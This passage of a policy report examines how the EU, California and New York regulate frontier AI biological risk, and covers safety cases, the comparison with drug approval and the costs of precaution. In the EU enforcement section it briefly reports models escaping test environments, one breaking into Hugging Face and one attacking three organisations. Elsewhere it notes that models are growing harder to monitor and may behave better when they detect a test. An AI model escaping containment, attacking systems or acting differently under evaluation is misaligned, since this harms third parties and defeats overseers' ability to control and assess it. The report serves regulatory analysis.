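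The company, not the AI Office, decides before release whether the risks are acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, and normally sends the Office its full model report by the day of release. That report includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets much less, since none of the three 2025 model reports that Reed and colleagues compared included an example question. But the Office does not license models, so a doubtful test doesn't stop a release unless the Office intervenes.

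### How the EU has used its powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a spokesman emphasised in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

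The power to run evaluations is the most useful of these when a company's own results are hard to repeat, but it also takes the most staff. Stan counts 36 people, far fewer than the 100 that the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted in the AI Office's safety unit. Those experts also called for higher pay for technical specialists and faster hiring, and complained that staff faced so many urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

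The first major test of the powers concerns models that got out of control, not misuse by customers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office found that the two companies had volunteered too little documentation and sent them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

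The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, so regulators as well as researchers are now considering how models' written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). One obstacle is that the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned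 whether the Act applies that broadly. The Code covers development before release, which supports the Commission's reading, but a voluntary code can't extend the law.

For biological misuse, GovAI found that the Office can't readily compare companies' risk evaluations, because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also found that evaluations pay less consistent attention to programmes for trusted users, and that the Office can see little of how companies respond to worrying findings. GovAI's nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting uplift and a list that matches each level of ability with a named response. The list would make it harder for a company to decide what a result means after seeing it.

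A regulator can also give every model the same test, which would make scores easier to compare, provided companies can't train on its questions. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI. GovAI belongs to the same group, so it has an interest in better evaluations as well as expertise in them.

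Specialised biological models may escape these rules altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* cites the Commission's guidelines for classifying general-purpose models. Their criteria are a large amount of training computation and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that generates only protein sequences may not qualify, even though the Act's criteria for systemic risk mention biological sequences.

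### State disclosure laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach in its title as a response to a dilemma, since acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose the evidence and allows government bodies to check their claims.

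Verification is the weaker half so far. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the disclosures come mainly from the developers themselves and that no California law sets a safety standard a model must meet before release. The legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and annual outside audits, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53, with safety and liability provisions traded away.

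California has since passed SB 813, which creates a system of government-approved auditors that companies may choose to hire. If someone sues over harm from the AI, the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. That gives companies a reason to seek an audit, though perhaps a lenient one. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory verification and on auditors based inside companies.

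New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk-management documents and report safety incidents, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The largest developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York could eventually require more detail about tests than the act does.

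California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002 per cent of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The state laws probably depend more on publicity, whistleblowers and the threat of lawsuits than on fines.

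The hypothetical outbreak might not trigger California's reporting duty. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Because 12 people fell ill, the company could argue that the attack was too small to count. The EU Code, by contrast, covers any death that a model contributed to.

Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is persuasive while the science of testing is so immature, because a fixed pass mark could soon become meaningless. But disclosure only produces evidence, and someone still needs the power and expertise to act on it.

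The federal government may still override these laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government has to win in court or persuade Congress to act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would override state laws for three years. In November, Moses still treated SB 53 as current law, as did Ziosi and colleagues.

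### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. Britain began requiring safety cases for oil platforms after a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described adopting safety cases and reviewing a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

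A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the chatbot in the invented outbreak, the main claim might be that its release won't meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Three smaller claims could support it:

- The filters stop almost all dangerous requests, as shown by paid attackers' attempts to get past them.
- The company notices and suspends users who keep trying, as shown by its monitoring records.
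- Anything that gets through adds little to what people can find online, as shown by an uplift trial.

Laying out the argument shows how much depends on each claim. Suppose each of the three claims independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true. The chance that the model is safe is 73 per cent (0.9<sup>3</sup>) if all three must be true, but 99.9 per cent if any one is enough. A reader could draw either conclusion from a model report that lists the three results without explaining how they fit together. As with stacked safeguards, the 99.9 per cent figure is too high if one weakness could defeat several claims at once.

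A developer can make a strong safety case without explaining a model's internals if it can rely on barriers around the model. OpenAI, for example, now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Engineers can test such barriers repeatedly. An equally strong case is harder to make for a public chatbot because strangers need access to the model, so the evidence depends on how well the model handles requests that nobody has tried.

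Critics worry that the author of a safety case sets out to prove that the system is safe and stops looking for reasons why it isn't. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Reviewers of AI safety cases also lack settled standards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. A safety case makes weak evidence easier to find, but only if someone other than its author has the access and authority to look for it.

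### The comparison with medicines

Some people object that regulators don't need explanations, because they approve medicines on trial results even when nobody knows how the medicines work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, about 70 years before researchers discovered its main mechanism, and they still disagree about how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, yet in 1998 the US regulator approved it for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls on who could have it. Researchers didn't identify the protein behind the birth defects until 2010. On this view, trials and restricted access might be enough for a chatbot too.

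A medicine contains the same compound in every trial, and its manufacturer needs permission for important changes, whereas a developer can alter a model overnight and keep its name. This difference is a reason to control versions rather than demand explanations. The Code already does this in part. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines the case for its safety, the signatory must repeat the full risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also normally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

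The more serious reply is that nobody is trying to make a medicine fail. A drug that fails in 1 per cent of a representative group of patients will probably fail in about 1 per cent of similar patients next year. But if a safeguard fails on 1 per cent of wordings, attackers will look for those wordings and share them, and the safeguard may then fail nearly every time for the people it most needs to stop. Antibiotics are a partial exception, because bacteria evolve resistance to them, and doctors respond by monitoring resistance and holding some drugs in reserve. Even so, bacteria don't deliberately search for weaknesses as attackers do.

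Drug trials also measure what regulators care about, such as whether patients recover, but nobody can run a trial that counts real biological attacks. An August overview from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's working group on biological evaluations, NTI (2026), distinguishes tests of a model, a finished system, its safeguards and its effect on human performance, and states that none of them directly measures biological risk. A model may also behave better when it detects signs of a test, a problem that doesn't arise with a patient's infection.

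A regulator can restrict a model without knowing how it works, since a repeated failure is reason enough. Controlled access and monitoring after release can also make a poorly understood product acceptable. But a model that passes its tests does not warrant the same confidence as a medicine that passes its trials. Explaining why a safeguard works could help close that gap.

### Precaution and the cost to research

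If the evidence doesn't establish how dangerous a model is, a regulator has to decide whether overestimating or underestimating the danger would be worse. The Code endorses the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. It also encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, though it says this precision takes more work.

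A rough calculation with invented figures shows why precaution appeals to regulators. Suppose an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and a restriction on AI models costs legitimate researchers $100 million a year. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by more than one in 100,000. No existing test can measure a change that small, and the laboratory trial would probably have missed even a doubling of novices' success.

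The same reasoning could justify almost any restriction when the harm is that large, so the calculation also has to include the lives and money lost to slower research. Suppose a natural pandemic of the same size has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, and slower vaccine research would raise its cost by 0.1 per cent, or $10 billion. That adds $10 billion × 0.02, or $200 million a year, to the cost of the restriction. The total is now $300 million a year, so the restriction is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by at least three in 100,000.

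More precise safeguards make the decision easier, even without new evidence about the danger. If a better filter cut the total cost by 85 per cent, to $45 million, the restriction would be worthwhile at a probability of about one in 220,000. Programmes that give verified scientists fewer restrictions also make the decision easier, but they shift some of the risk to the vetting, which is one reason GovAI wants companies to evaluate them separately.

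Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which examined earlier model reports, concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding precautions while it was uncertain about the danger. It also argued that reducing the uncertainty might require harder evaluations. Such uncertainty is a good reason to restrict a hosted model temporarily, since the company can loosen a filter within days if better tests show less danger than it feared. The case for caution is stronger before a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall them.
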